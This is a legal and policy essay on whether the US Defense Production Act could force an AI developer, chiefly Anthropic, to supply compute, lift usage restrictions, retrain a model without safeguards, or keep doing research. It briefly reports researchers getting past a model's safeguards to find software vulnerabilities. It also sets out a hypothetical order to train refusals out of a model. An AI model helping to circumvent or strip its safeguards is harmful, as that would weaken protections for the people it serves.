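Suppose a developer serves its main model on 40,000 chips, and paying customers need 36,000 of them at the busiest hours. The Pentagon already has a contract with the developer and doesn't object to the usage restrictions in it. It places a DO-rated order under that contract for the use of 6,000 chips, 24 hours a day for 90 days, starting in six weeks.

The developer has 4,000 chips to spare, so at busy hours it must free another 2,000, or about 5.6% of what its other customers are using. It might slow down some requests, postpone its own experiments or rent more chips from a cloud provider, which would have to treat the developer's request as a rated order too. If the developer normally charges $5 per chip-hour for reserved capacity, the Pentagon owes about $65 million for 13 million chip-hours. The new order couldn't take priority over another agency's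 existing DO order for some of the same chips, but a DX order could.

The government's case is strong here because the service already exists and has a price, and both sides can check whether the developer delivered it on time. Rozenshtein considers this use of the Act well established, and the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was about something else. A developer could still argue that the programme is unrelated to national defense, but that would be hard to maintain about a military network.

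### The same model without usage restrictions

Suppose the Pentagon orders the same 6,000 chips and the same weights, but replaces the developer's usage restrictions with a clause permitting any lawful use. The change creates no extra engineering work, but the government's legal case now depends on whether it is asking for new terms or a new product.

According to Rozenshtein, the government would argue that only the terms have changed, because the model has the same weights and would run identically with or without the restrictions. Anthropic would answer that the restrictions are part of the service it sells, and that it has never offered anyone an unrestricted Claude. That answer has some merit, since a security firm that supplies only unarmed guards could fairly call armed guarding a different service, even if it would send the same people.

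Under the Commerce rules, though, the company may be able to reject the order whichever side is right. If the restrictions are part of the product, the order is for a service the company doesn't perform, which is the second ground for rejection. If they are terms of sale, the Pentagon is refusing to meet the company's regular terms, which is the first ground. To establish that these terms are regular, Anthropic could show that the two restrictions it kept had always applied to its national security customers.

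The government could reply that "terms of sale or payment" means terms such as price, credit and delivery, not what a buyer does with the product afterwards. It could also point out that Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions in negotiation, which makes the whole set look less "regularly established" than a price list. The simplest reply is for Commerce to direct that neither ground applies. The company would then have to argue that the Act itself doesn't permit the order.

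Rozenshtein thinks the government could instead use the allocation power, since "upon such conditions" seems to let the President decide the terms on which a company supplies a service. But the phrase could also refer only to conditions on the recipient. Allocation in the Korean War meant rationing, and a rationing order naturally puts conditions on the people receiving the goods, such as what they may use their copper for. On that reading, the President could decide that the Pentagon gets Claude, but could not rewrite Anthropic's side of the contract. Bullock thought neither side's argument was "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the broad allocation language arguably favours the government, which seems right if a court goes by the words alone.

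### A model retrained without its trained safeguards

For the third order, the Pentagon has written 500 test requests about military tasks, and the model refuses 300 of them. The Pentagon wants a version that refuses no more than 10, loses no more than one point on a set of general tests, and arrives in 12 weeks. The developer estimates this will take 2,000 chips for three weeks and 25 staff for ten weeks. At the same $5 per chip-hour, the computing costs about $5 million, much less than in the first order. But the order is much harder to defend legally, because the developer now has to make something.

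The second ground for rejection fits better here than in the previous case, because a developer that has never sold a model without trained safeguards can say it doesn't supply one. The government's best answer is that the retrained model would be another version of Claude Gov, which Anthropic already makes for the Pentagon. Anthropic would reply that it decided for itself how Claude Gov should behave.

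The third ground may matter too. Developers sometimes train versions of their models with few safeguards to use in their own safety testing, and the Pentagon might ask for one of those. But the rules let a company reject an order for an item that it makes only for its own use, provided it has filled no orders for that item in the past two years. If it has sold some, it must accept rated orders up to the quantity, or the share of production, that it sold in that time. It's hard to know how this limit would apply to software. A developer that had sold one copy to a testing organisation might have to supply one to the Pentagon, which wouldn't need more than that.

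The rest of the procedure also works less well. There is no comparable unrated order on which to base the price. The developer must offer the earliest date it can meet, but it may not know whether the retraining will take ten weeks or thirty, and the Pentagon can't easily tell caution from deliberate delay. Section 707 also helps the developer less here. Baker points out that it doesn't mention tort claims, such as a lawsuit by someone the product has injured, and that liability is a particular worry when the government asks for something a company doesn't ordinarily make.

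Whether the Act allows such an order is an old question, and Baker shows that the text can be read either way. The President can require priority for performance "under" contracts or orders, which suggests that a contract must already exist. The later words about requiring "acceptance" could refer to any new contract, or only to new orders under an existing one. Baker concludes that if Congress meant companies to accept contracts for things they don't ordinarily supply, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law". Even under the narrow reading, the Act could still have applied to Anthropic, because it had a contract with the Pentagon. But an order under that contract would presumably have been subject to the restrictions the Pentagon wanted to remove.

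FEMA and the Department of Homeland Security seem to take the opposite view. According to Baker, the agencies' websites describe companies as obliged to accept new contracts, even for products they don't ordinarily make. President Obama's 2012 delegation also refers to a power "to require acceptance and priority performance of contracts". And the Act's test is whether a company is "capable" of the work, not whether it has done it before. This is perhaps the government's best argument, since a developer that trained the safeguards into a model is very likely capable of training them out.

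The Commerce rules don't settle whether a Title I order can compel a company to provide items it doesn't already supply. They include an exception for such items, which Commerce would need only if it thought orders for them might otherwise be binding. But the exception applies by default, which shows that Commerce doesn't ordinarily expect companies to fill these orders.

The ventilator orders of 2020 are the nearest thing to a precedent. On 18 March Trump found that ventilators and protective equipment met the Act's test for scarce and critical materials, and gave the health secretary Title I powers over medical supplies. Nine days later he told the secretary to require General Motors to accept contracts for ventilators. Requiring a car company to make a medical device seems at first to fit the broad reading.

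However, General Motors had already agreed to build ventilators with Ventec, a company that designed and sold them. Ford also worked with medical device makers. Baker reads these cases as showing that officials handled the question company by company, without deciding what the Act requires. Nobody asked the car makers to invent a ventilator, and they didn't object on principle to making one. The AI equivalent would be having one developer run a second developer's finished model on its own chips, with the second developer's help. An order to retrain a model over the objections of the only people who know how it was trained would go well beyond that.

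Rozenshtein concludes that an order becomes harder to defend the further it moves from priority access to existing products. The government could reasonably argue that retraining is "development" under the Act's definition of services. But that definition doesn't settle whether the President can make a company start performing a service. Such an order would also face constitutional objections.

### How far the allocation power goes

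Baker describes the allocation power as the kind of language that government lawyers "sneak into legislation when no one is watching". In 2021, Baker found that presidents seemed not to have used it since the Korean War, except to designate aircraft for a civil reserve fleet. According to Baker, the Biden administration used priority contracts to direct vaccine materials where it wanted them, which Baker calls "soft" allocation. Rozenshtein, by contrast, counts the redirection of pandemic supplies as actual use of the allocation power. Either way, courts have rarely had to decide what "manner", "conditions" and "extent" mean.

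The second Trump administration has been less hesitant. Early in 2026, Trump made the scarcity finding for phosphorus and glyphosate-based weedkillers in an executive order, the White House's *Promoting the National Defense by Ensuring an Adequate Supply of Elemental Phosphorus*. On 30 July he made the same finding for recoverable critical minerals, such as battery scrap, in the White House's *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 101 of the Defense Production Act* (2026). A week later Commerce issued an allocation order prohibiting exports of shredded lithium-ion batteries and tungsten scrap without its permission. The order took effect on 27 August and lasts a year unless Commerce extends it, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

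Commerce also skipped the usual public consultation, using a provision of the Act for "urgent and compelling circumstances", according to another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). A developer therefore may not get a long comment period before an allocation order.

The scrap order directs where existing goods can go, but doesn't require anyone to produce more or better scrap. The form of an allocation order suits that purpose, because the Code of Federal Regulations requires it to describe the required action in detail and give specific start and end dates. Commerce could write one for computing capacity without much trouble, such as an order to reserve 6,000 chips for defence work from 1 March to 30 May. It could probably write one that assigns access to a finished model, if a court accepted that the power covers software. For a retrained model, it would have to argue that a company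 can allocate something it doesn't have yet, which strains the ordinary meaning of "allocate".

### Who got new models first in summer 2026

In July 2026 the White House was reportedly doing something that looked much like allocation. Until then, Anthropic and OpenAI had themselves chosen which companies and agencies could use their most powerful models early. CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that the administration had taken over that choice, citing two people familiar with the matter. One said the government would have to explicitly approve the partners involved in future releases. The administration had also just launched Gold Eagle, a programme for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities with private companies, and a source said the programme would put the White House in charge of which companies got new models.

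A White House official denied this. The official told CNBC that companies' dealings with government experts were "voluntary" and that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". The official cited the executive order of 2 June, in which Trump asks developers to give the government early access for testing. But that order can't give the government power to approve customers because, as the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* points out, it expressly does not authorise any mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

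The administration did use legal compulsion a few weeks earlier, under a different law. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic withdrew them from the public. Later that month, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Commerce lifted the restrictions on Anthropic's models on 30 June. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) treats this as part of a pattern of reversals.

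The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that Trump had taken control of releases "without any explicit statutory authority from Congress". This claim is too broad for the June block, since export controls rest on a statute, but it seems fair for the July decisions. The official who spoke to CNBC named no law requiring a company to accept the government's list of customers, and the public accounts don't mention the Defense Production Act. The voluntary framework that officials completed in August might have clarified the legal basis, but it was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

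Title I might have provided a legal basis. A formal allocation order would have needed a published text, an end date and possibly a finding that the models were scarce. Scarcity would be hard to justify for software that costs almost nothing to copy, though easier for the chips that run it. An informal request needs none of these and gives a company less to challenge in court. It works only if companies comply, and after June they had reason to. Baker had noted in 2021 that an unused power can be enough for the government to get its way in a consultation.

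The comparison is also limited because a developer could comply by waiting in June and July, but waiting in February would have counted as a refusal. In June and July the government was deciding who could use models that developers had already finished and wanted to release, whereas in February the Pentagon wanted something that Anthropic didn't want to supply.

### When the powers expire and what Congress may change

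The Act appears to run until 11 December 2026, assuming that September's stopgap spending law kept the extension in the Senate's draft. Trump's use of the Act on 22 October is consistent with that extension. The government would need another extension to place a rated order for AI after 11 December. The separate Title I power to direct materials and services to maximise domestic energy supplies would remain, because under a 1975 law it does not expire with the rest of the Act.

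H.R. 7688, the bill that would renew the Act for five years, might also restrict when the President can use Title I. The Congressional Research Service reads it as allowing Title I orders only in response to a national emergency declared by the President, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. If that reading is right and the bill had been law in February, the Pentagon would have had to link any Title I order against Anthropic to one of these. That might not have been much of an obstacle, because Presidents can declare national emergencies on their own and dozens of declarations are in force at any time.

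But the bill text that the U.S. House of Representatives printed in April seems narrower. It adds the emergency requirement to the existing limit on controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. An order like the one on battery scrap would therefore need an emergency, and could last no more than a year, plus one extension of up to 180 days. A rated order for the Pentagon's own use doesn't control general distribution, so on a literal reading the President could still place one without an emergency. All three orders in the example above would be of this kind.

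The bill would also raise the maximum fine from $10,000 to $100,000, which is still small for a large developer. Its stricter test, that an order be necessary and not merely appropriate, would have been hard to reconcile with Trump's announcement on 27 February that the government didn't need Anthropic's technology.

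## Whether research effort can be ordered

Orders for computing capacity, unrestricted access or retraining would not get the Pentagon the next model. To get that model, the Pentagon would have to order continued development, and it would need a way to tell whether the developer had complied.

An inspector can fairly easily tell whether a manufacturer has filled an order for artillery shells by counting them, testing a sample and checking the delivery date. Suppose the Pentagon orders a developer to deliver a better model for planning supply routes every quarter. The developer delivers one that is barely better and reports that its most promising ideas failed. The report may well be true, since ideas often fail even at companies that badly want them to succeed. But an outsider can't easily tell such a failure from one in which capable people did only what the order said.

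The researchers doing the work are the ones who could tell whether they are making a real effort. Every day they decide which data to add, which odd results to investigate, and whether an idea that helped a small model is worth testing on a larger one. They base these choices largely on recent experience that they haven't written down. A buyer can use a specification to dispute a faulty shell with a factory manager, but without one, the buyer mostly has to take the researchers' word for what was worth trying.

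Part 35 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the US government's buying rules, long stated that research work usually can't be described precisely in advance, which normally rules out a fixed price. It recommended contracts that reimburse the company's costs, under which the company in effect promises to try. The government can rely on that promise much more when the company hopes for another contract than when it signed to avoid prosecution.

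### How much of the work is experiment

Spending on computing roughly indicates how much of a developer's work is research of this kind. The research group Epoch AI separates the final training run, which produces the released version, from the experimental runs that prepare for it, often called derisking runs. An order could describe a final run quite well by naming the training recipe, the number of chips and the dates.

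The most recent breakdown, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), combines an earlier estimate for OpenAI with figures that two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed when they listed their shares in Hong Kong.

| Developer | Period of spending | Research and development computing | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
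| OpenAI | 2024 | About $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest of the money went on experiments, basic research, models that the companies never released, and synthetic data, which is training material that other models write. The percentages are uncertain. About 40% of MiniMax's final-run spending comes from a guess about one model, Hailuo 02, and leaving out the Hailuo family lowers MiniMax's share to about 12%. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the calculations than of the spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

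There is no similar breakdown for Anthropic. It reportedly spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, out of total expenses that Epoch AI puts at about $9.7 billion, but the training figure doesn't separate experiments from final runs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that about half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to research and development and half to answering users. If final runs still took a tenth of the research half, they used around 5% of OpenAI's computing that year.

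If a government ordered only the research it could describe, the order would cover perhaps a tenth to a quarter of the research computing. It could try to order the rest by quantity, for example by requiring 400 experiments, but the developer would still choose which experiments to run.

A cleverer order would let the developer do its research for paying customers and then demand each finished model. Denain and Wu point out that if most of the spending is exploration, a competitor that learns what worked can repeat the result for a fraction of the cost. The government could benefit in the same way. The order would require the company to give the Pentagon each model within 30 days of releasing it to the public, roughly the rule in Hegseth's January strategy. Officials could check compliance by comparing the public model with the one the Pentagon received.

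This is probably the most workable version of the fourth demand. But it compels only delivery, so the research would still depend on the developer's commercial motives. The developer could release models less often or keep its best ones for its own use. The order also would not cover work that only the military needs, such as repairing a fault that appears on a classified network, because there would be no public model to compare that work with.

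### When a penalty makes the model worse

The Pentagon could instead set a target, such as a score on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions), and punish the developer for missing it. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why that can backfire. They considered an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. If the tasks compete for the worker's time, a stronger reward for the measured tasks pulls effort away from the others. For example, if a school pays teachers by test scores, scores may rise while teachers put less effort into the rest of their work.

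For a developer, the unmeasured task might be making the model reliable in situations that no test covers. Suppose the developer has 100 engineer-weeks to divide between raising the benchmark score and improving reliability. The first weeks spent on either task help most, so let the benchmark score be 10 times the square root of the weeks spent on it, and let reliability follow the same rule. The Pentagon values a point of each equally, and so does the developer at first, because it cares about its reputation. The government then fines the developer *p* for every point by which the benchmark score falls short of 100, where a fine of 1 hurts the developer as much as losing a point on either task.

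If *b* is the number of weeks spent on the benchmark and *r* the number spent on reliability, the developer chooses them to make this as large as possible:

10√*b* + 10√*r* − *p*(100 − 10√*b*), where *b* + *r* = 100

It does best when the last week spent on each task brings the same gain, which happens when *b*/*r* = (1 + *p*)². Rounded to whole numbers, the results are:

| Fine per missing point | Weeks on benchmark | Weeks on reliability | Benchmark score | Reliability | Total value to the Pentagon |
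|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 71 | 71 | 141 |
| 1 | 80 | 20 | 89 | 45 | 134 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 95 | 32 | 126 |

Officials would see the score rise from 71 to 95 and could reasonably conclude that the fine was working, even though the model had become less useful to them.

That assumes the developer cares about quality. A developer that cares nothing about the military version would spend no time on reliability, however small the fine. If the order forced it to use all 100 weeks, it would score a perfect 100 on the benchmark and zero on reliability, for a total of 100.

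Holmström and Milgrom's remedy is to weaken the reward, and sometimes to pay a flat wage. This works only if the worker will do a reasonable job without being pushed, as they assumed. The assumption is reasonable for most salaried staff and for most suppliers who want to keep a customer, but not for a company ordered to do work it has refused. Weak rewards are therefore useless under compulsion, and the government is left with strong ones, which distort effort.

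The example is exaggerated in one respect, because the two tasks needn't compete. Much of the work that raises a model's score on a good test also makes the model more reliable. The Pentagon could also improve the test by keeping its questions secret, changing them often and using many kinds. But even a large secret test covers only the failures that somebody anticipated, and soldiers will use the model in unforeseen conditions.

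### Milestones, audits and officials on site

A government lawyer would object that agencies routinely manage uncertain research by breaking it into milestones, auditing the spending and sending people to monitor the work.

Milestones work well where both sides can specify the next step. To have trained safeguards removed, the Pentagon could ask for a trial on a small model in week 4, a first full version in week 8 and the final version in week 12. Open-ended research needs new milestones whenever a result changes the plan, and the people who best know what the next one should be work for the developer and can propose an easy one if they are reluctant.

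Audits can catch crude evasion. Cloud bills and chip logs would show whether the developer had put 20,000 chips on the project, and personnel records would show who was working on it, but none of these would show whether the experiments were good. A more promising audit would compare the military model with the developer's civilian models. If the public Claude improved quickly for a year while the military version hardly improved, Anthropic would have to explain the difference, and a judge could see why without understanding the training method. A developer could avoid showing such a difference only by slowing down both, which would badly hurt its business. This narrows the gap considerably for abilities that both versions share, but for abilities that only the military wants, there would again be nothing to compare.

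The government might try to secure research effort by placing officials on site. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration official and the main author of its AI action plan, predicted during the February dispute that an order under Title I would probably put defence staff inside Anthropic, deeply involved in decisions about training and safeguards. He meant this as a warning and called the result the quasi-nationalisation of a leading developer.

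Such officials would need enough expertise to notice when a developer had failed to run a useful experiment. Baker quotes the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body Congress set up, which in 2021 called the shortage of skilled people "the government's most conspicuous AI deficit". The government has since built up a team of evaluators at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but testing a finished model takes different skills from directing the research behind it. If officials only watched, the developer would still make the research choices, but if they started picking the experiments, the developer could blame them for a disappointing model.

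### Staff who can leave

All these methods depend on the researchers staying. Title I's priorities clause covers "contracts or orders (other than contracts of employment)", so the President can't use it to make an engineer take a job or remain in one. The allocation clause has no such exception and covers services, so a government lawyer could argue that the President may allocate engineers' labour directly. That argument looks weak because it would make the exception in the priorities clause pointless and would conflict with the Constitution.

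The Thirteenth Amendment bans involuntary servitude except as punishment for a crime. In *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911) and *Pollock v. Williams* (1944), the Supreme Court applied it to strike down state laws that in practice made it a crime to quit a job after taking an advance on wages. The Court does allow some duties that citizens owe the state, including military service. Congress could in principle restore the draft, which lapsed in 1973, and the army could then assign conscripted engineers to a laboratory, but this would require a new law and be politically difficult. President Roosevelt asked for a national service law covering civilian work in January 1944, during World War II, and Congress never passed one.

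The amendment protects people, not companies, so Anthropic couldn't rely on it to refuse an order. If a judge issued an injunction, employees who knew about it would have to obey it while they worked there, but they could resign at any time.

Resignations would hurt a developer more than most factories. A car plant that loses a third of its workers can train new ones on the same machines, whereas a laboratory might never recover from losing the twenty people who know why the last training run worked. The Act allows compelled acceptance only for a company "capable" of the work, and after enough departures the developer could truthfully say that it no longer was. (AI agents that carry out research may gradually weaken this limit.)

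Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI commentator who writes as thezvi (2026), argued in *Anthropic and the Department of War* that if Anthropic dropped its two restrictions in February 2026, it might lose a very large fraction of its employees, and that technical staff would "quit in droves" if the government took effective control. Ball reported that researchers at rival developers held similar and often stricter principles. Boaz Barak of OpenAI wrote publicly that government use of AI for mass surveillance of Americans was "the last thing I want", and Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, agreed that such surveillance would violate the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches.

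These remarks show that the objection was not limited to Anthropic. But they are not threats to resign, and Mowshowitz, who openly sided with the company, was predicting other people's career decisions.

An earlier protest suggests some caution about that prediction. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) quotes their demand that Google stay out of "the business of war" as an example of the trouble a developer may have if its staff joined to build AI rather than to work on defence. Google decided not to renew the contract, and only about a dozen people were reported to have resigned. But Google was free to give in, and a company under a Title I order would not be, so no protest milder than resignation could succeed there.

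However, an employee with shares to sell once Anthropic goes public has a strong financial reason to stay for another year, whatever the Pentagon does. Investors valued the company at $965 billion in May 2026, and it had since filed papers to list its shares, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Such an employee could also stay without working very hard on the military version, which would be difficult to prove.

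### An order to stop

The export controls that Commerce placed on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 restricted access to the models rather than requiring work on them, and Anthropic complied within hours. It had released both on 9 June. They used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for a small group of partners working on cyber defence. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter barring all foreign nationals from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the ban covered people inside the United States, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

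Commerce didn't publish the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the letter's most likely legal basis. The Act lets Commerce privately tell a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Commerce had regularly sent such letters about shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never one that covered every foreigner in the world.

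Compliance with the order was easy to check. Any customer could see that Fable had stopped answering, and no official had to judge whether Anthropic was trying hard enough. Some parts would have been harder to verify from outside, such as whether foreign employees had lost access to the company's internal systems. An order to halt research would be even harder to verify, because a training run looks much like any other use of a data centre. But an inspector would still be checking for activity, which leaves traces in power use and chip logs, rather than judging effort.

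Commerce lifted the controls 18 days later, as Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported, and by then it had also obtained some technical work. The government was concerned about a report in which Amazon researchers had got past Fable's safeguards and had the model identify software vulnerabilities. In response, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and blocks dangerous ones. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company also promised to assign staff to work alongside government testers, form joint research teams and set aside significant computing for the research.

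This episode is the best recent evidence that governments can compel maintenance. Commerce did not need to order a repair, because keeping a valuable product off the market gave Anthropic, which was preparing to list its shares, a strong reason to find one quickly. A stop order can therefore motivate a company to do the work in a way that a rated order does not.

The method has limits. It works when the developer badly wants to release the product and the two sides agree on a testable fault. Anthropic wanted Fable back and regarded the new classifier as an addition to safeguards it already believed in. Nobody knows how the company would respond to a threat to block Claude unless it built something it objected to on principle. Bove notes that Amodei had reportedly refused an earlier request to withdraw Fable voluntarily. The promises of joint research are also much harder to check than the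 classifier. Commerce could confirm that Anthropic had assigned a team but would struggle to judge the team's quality.

The repair also had a drawback of the kind Holmström and Milgrom described. Effort went to the one behaviour that the government had complained about, and the new classifier flags and blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic also found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities anyway. Anthropic had a commercial reason to disclose the false flags and promise to reduce them. A developer working under protest for a customer it never wanted would have less reason to do either.

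The June order could also have hindered maintenance, because it barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the models and some of those employees might have done the repairs. A government that wanted to compel continued development would have to keep its export controls from applying to the laboratory.

### How governments have bought research

The United States has generally paid for the research it needed most urgently. Roosevelt created the Office of Scientific Research and Development in June 1941 under the engineer Vannevar Bush. The office signed more than two thousand contracts with universities and companies. Work under these contracts produced much of the country's wartime radar, as well as the proximity fuze, which sets off a shell near its target.

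A typical contract required the laboratory to investigate a named problem and report its findings. The office reimbursed the costs, on the principle that a contractor should neither profit nor lose. Many contracts also let the contractor keep the patents on its inventions but gave the government a free licence. This arrangement was close to a flat wage in Holmström and Milgrom's terms, and it worked because the scientists wanted to win the war.

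During the Second World War, the US government was willing to use compulsion. It directed factories under the War Powers Acts and used priority ratings to get equipment for research laboratories. Individual researchers also faced some pressure, since a young physicist who left a radar project might lose his draft deferment. But the people who did the research had agreed to do it. A developer that objects to the work on principle is a much worse candidate for a voluntary research contract than MIT was in 1941.

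Title III of the Defense Production Act takes the same approach by letting the government fund the development of technology. According to Baker's summary, before using Title III the President must find, among other things, that industry "cannot or will not" provide the needed capacity in a reasonable time without help. "Will not" presumably refers to companies that see no profit in the work rather than ones that object to it, but either way the remedy under Title III is funding.

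The amounts available under Title III are modest by the standards of AI. According to the Congressional Research Service, purchases and subsidies of more than $50 million to address a single industrial shortfall need an act of Congress. OpenAI spent about a hundred times that on research computing in 2024. Loans above $50 million need only advance notice to the relevant committees, which the President can waive in a national emergency. If Congress appropriated more, Title III could pay for a great deal of development, but only by a company willing to take the money.

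A company could argue that the President can't order development because Congress chose to pay for it in Title III. Title I's silence about research gives that argument some support, but the government has a good reply. The sentence in Title III that provides loans for developing technological processes also provides them for "the production of essential materials", and Title I plainly covers orders for production. Congress could have treated development the same way, offering money for it in one title and letting the President compel it in the other.

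The government would then point out that the Act's definition of services includes the word "development" and applies throughout the Act, including to the services that Title I lets the President allocate. Rozenshtein leaves open whether courts would accept this argument even for retraining. On the text alone, it seems to defeat the claim that Congress kept development out of Title I altogether.

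This argument is less convincing for open-ended research. The company could answer that the definition already has a use in Title III, where the government pays for services, so the word "development" needn't mean that the President can order a company to begin developing something. If the developer had already signed a research contract, the President could use the priorities power to put that contract ahead of the company's other work. Without such a contract, the government would have to rely on compelled acceptance or allocation. Computing time and the working hours of a team doing research for other customers are both existing resources that the President might allocate. A court might let the President direct computing time to the Pentagon, but directing the team's hours would mean telling particular people what to work on, and they could refuse by leaving.

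## How courts would treat an order to retrain or keep developing a model

A developer that received an order to retrain or keep developing its model could reject the order and see whether the Commerce Department overruled the rejection. If Commerce did, it would be safer to start work under protest and sue at once, the course Bullock expected.

The developer would ask for a temporary restraining order, which usually lasts a couple of weeks, and then for a preliminary injunction, which can last until the case ends. For both, the judge considers whether the developer is likely to win, whether it faces harm that money can't repair later, how the hardship to each side compares, and what serves the public interest. Courts can rule quickly. Anthropic sued over its supply-chain-risk designation on 9 March 2026, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California granted a preliminary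 injunction on 26 March. If the Pentagon ordered a retrained model within 12 weeks, a ruling after 17 days would come well before delivery. An order to lift usage restrictions would leave much less time, because the military may already have the model and only the terms would have to change.

On the public interest, the government would cite *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), in which the Supreme Court lifted limits on the Navy's sonar training that lower courts had imposed to protect whales. The Court gave great weight to what senior officers said they needed. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, took a similar view on 8 April 2026, when it refused to suspend a second designation of Anthropic under another statute. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained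 risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference in wartime procurement.

A retraining order would cause harm other than lost revenue. The developer can't recall a model it has handed over, and courts treat even a short loss of free speech as irreparable harm. But if the judge doubted that the order affected speech, the government could answer that it was paying for the work.

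Judges usually decide whether a statute allows something before they consider whether the Constitution forbids it, so the argument would start with Title I. It would also matter who signed the order. In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), the Supreme Court held that the President is not an "agency" under the Administrative Procedure Act, so a court can't overturn his order just for being arbitrary. In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), it held that courts can't review how he uses discretion that a statute leaves to him. Title I gives him broad discretion, since it covers whatever he "deems necessary or appropriate". If Trump signed the order, a developer would probably fail by arguing that the military didn't need a retrained model, and would have to argue that Title I doesn't permit orders of that kind.

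### Why there are so few cases

Although the Pentagon places rated orders constantly, no court appears to have decided whether the Act lets the government make an unwilling company produce something new. Most rated orders are for things the supplier already sells, at a normal price. A supplier with a complaint can ask Commerce to adjust the order, and usually cares more about its next contract than about winning a lawsuit. The government has rarely used its powers aggressively enough to provoke a legal challenge. Most of the existing cases arose after a company complied with an order and somebody lost money as a result.

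In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), McDonnell Douglas had delivered about 90 jets late to Eastern during the Vietnam War, and blamed the government for pressing it and its suppliers to put military work first. Much of this pressure was informal, with no rated order behind it. A jury awarded Eastern about $24.5 million. A federal appeals court overturned the verdict, holding that informal government priorities, like formal ones, could excuse the delay, and that Congress had given the executive wide latitude in running the priorities system.

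The McDonnell Douglas case is good authority for deferring to the government on whose order comes first. But the company was already making the planes and wanted the court to find that the government had compelled it to put other orders first, so the court was not asked how far the government could go against a company that objected.

A wartime precedent on the allocation power may help the government more. The Second War Powers Act authorised the President to allocate materials, and its wording was nearly the same as Title I's, including the phrase "upon such conditions". In *L. P. Steuart & Bro. v. Bowles* (1944), a Washington heating-oil dealer had sold oil without collecting ration coupons, and officials barred it for a year from receiving oil for resale. The dealer argued that this was a punishment Congress had never authorised. The Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that a President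 who can allocate scarce oil can keep it away from dealers who waste it. The Court read the allocation language broadly, but the order only withheld goods from the dealer and didn't require it to make any.

In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court refused, 6–2, to make the government reimburse two chemical companies for their shares of a settlement over a product they had made under the compulsion of the Act. Hercules and the other company had made Agent Orange, the herbicide used in Vietnam, to the military's specification. Veterans sued the manufacturers over their illnesses, and the manufacturers settled for $180 million in 1984. Section 707 of the Act might have given the two companies a defence against the veterans, but it didn't oblige the government to pay if they settled anyway.

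A developer that removed trained safeguards on the Pentagon's orders would want a written promise of indemnity. It might also have the defence that the Supreme Court recognised in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), which protects a military contractor that followed "reasonably precise specifications" and warned the government of dangers the contractor knew about. A list of which refusals to remove could count as a precise specification, but an instruction to keep improving the model almost certainly couldn't. A developer under such an open-ended order would therefore have less protection, even though it would make more of the design decisions itself.

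### The Apple case

None of these companies asked a court to excuse it from making something. Apple came closer in 2016, in a Brooklyn drug case. The government asked magistrate judge James Orenstein to order Apple to bypass the lock on a suspect's iPhone. It relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to support their other powers. Orenstein refused because Congress had considered what help technology companies must give investigators and hadn't imposed this duty. He wrote that the government wanted the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer". He also objected that the government's theory set no principled limit on making a company act against its deepest values.

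The Brooklyn phone ran an old operating system, and Apple had unlocked such phones for investigators dozens of times, so Orenstein was refusing to order help that Apple already knew how to give. In a parallel case about a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California, another magistrate judge ordered Apple to write new software. Apple estimated that this would take six to ten people two to four weeks, or at most 40 person-weeks. The retraining order in the earlier example would take 250 person-weeks (25 staff for ten weeks). The FBI got into the San Bernardino phone another way before a higher court could rule, and prosecutors dropped the Brooklyn appeal after someone supplied the passcode.

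Rozenshtein considers the analogy instructive but incomplete, because the All Writs Act only fills gaps in courts' powers, whereas the Defense Production Act expressly grants a power to compel. That difference seems large, because Orenstein's main reason was that Congress had withheld the authority. A developer could make that argument about Title I only for new products or research, where the text is ambiguous. The analogy is strongest in suggesting that a judge would likely be uncomfortable ordering a company to build something at odds with its own product.

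### Whether Congress spoke clearly enough

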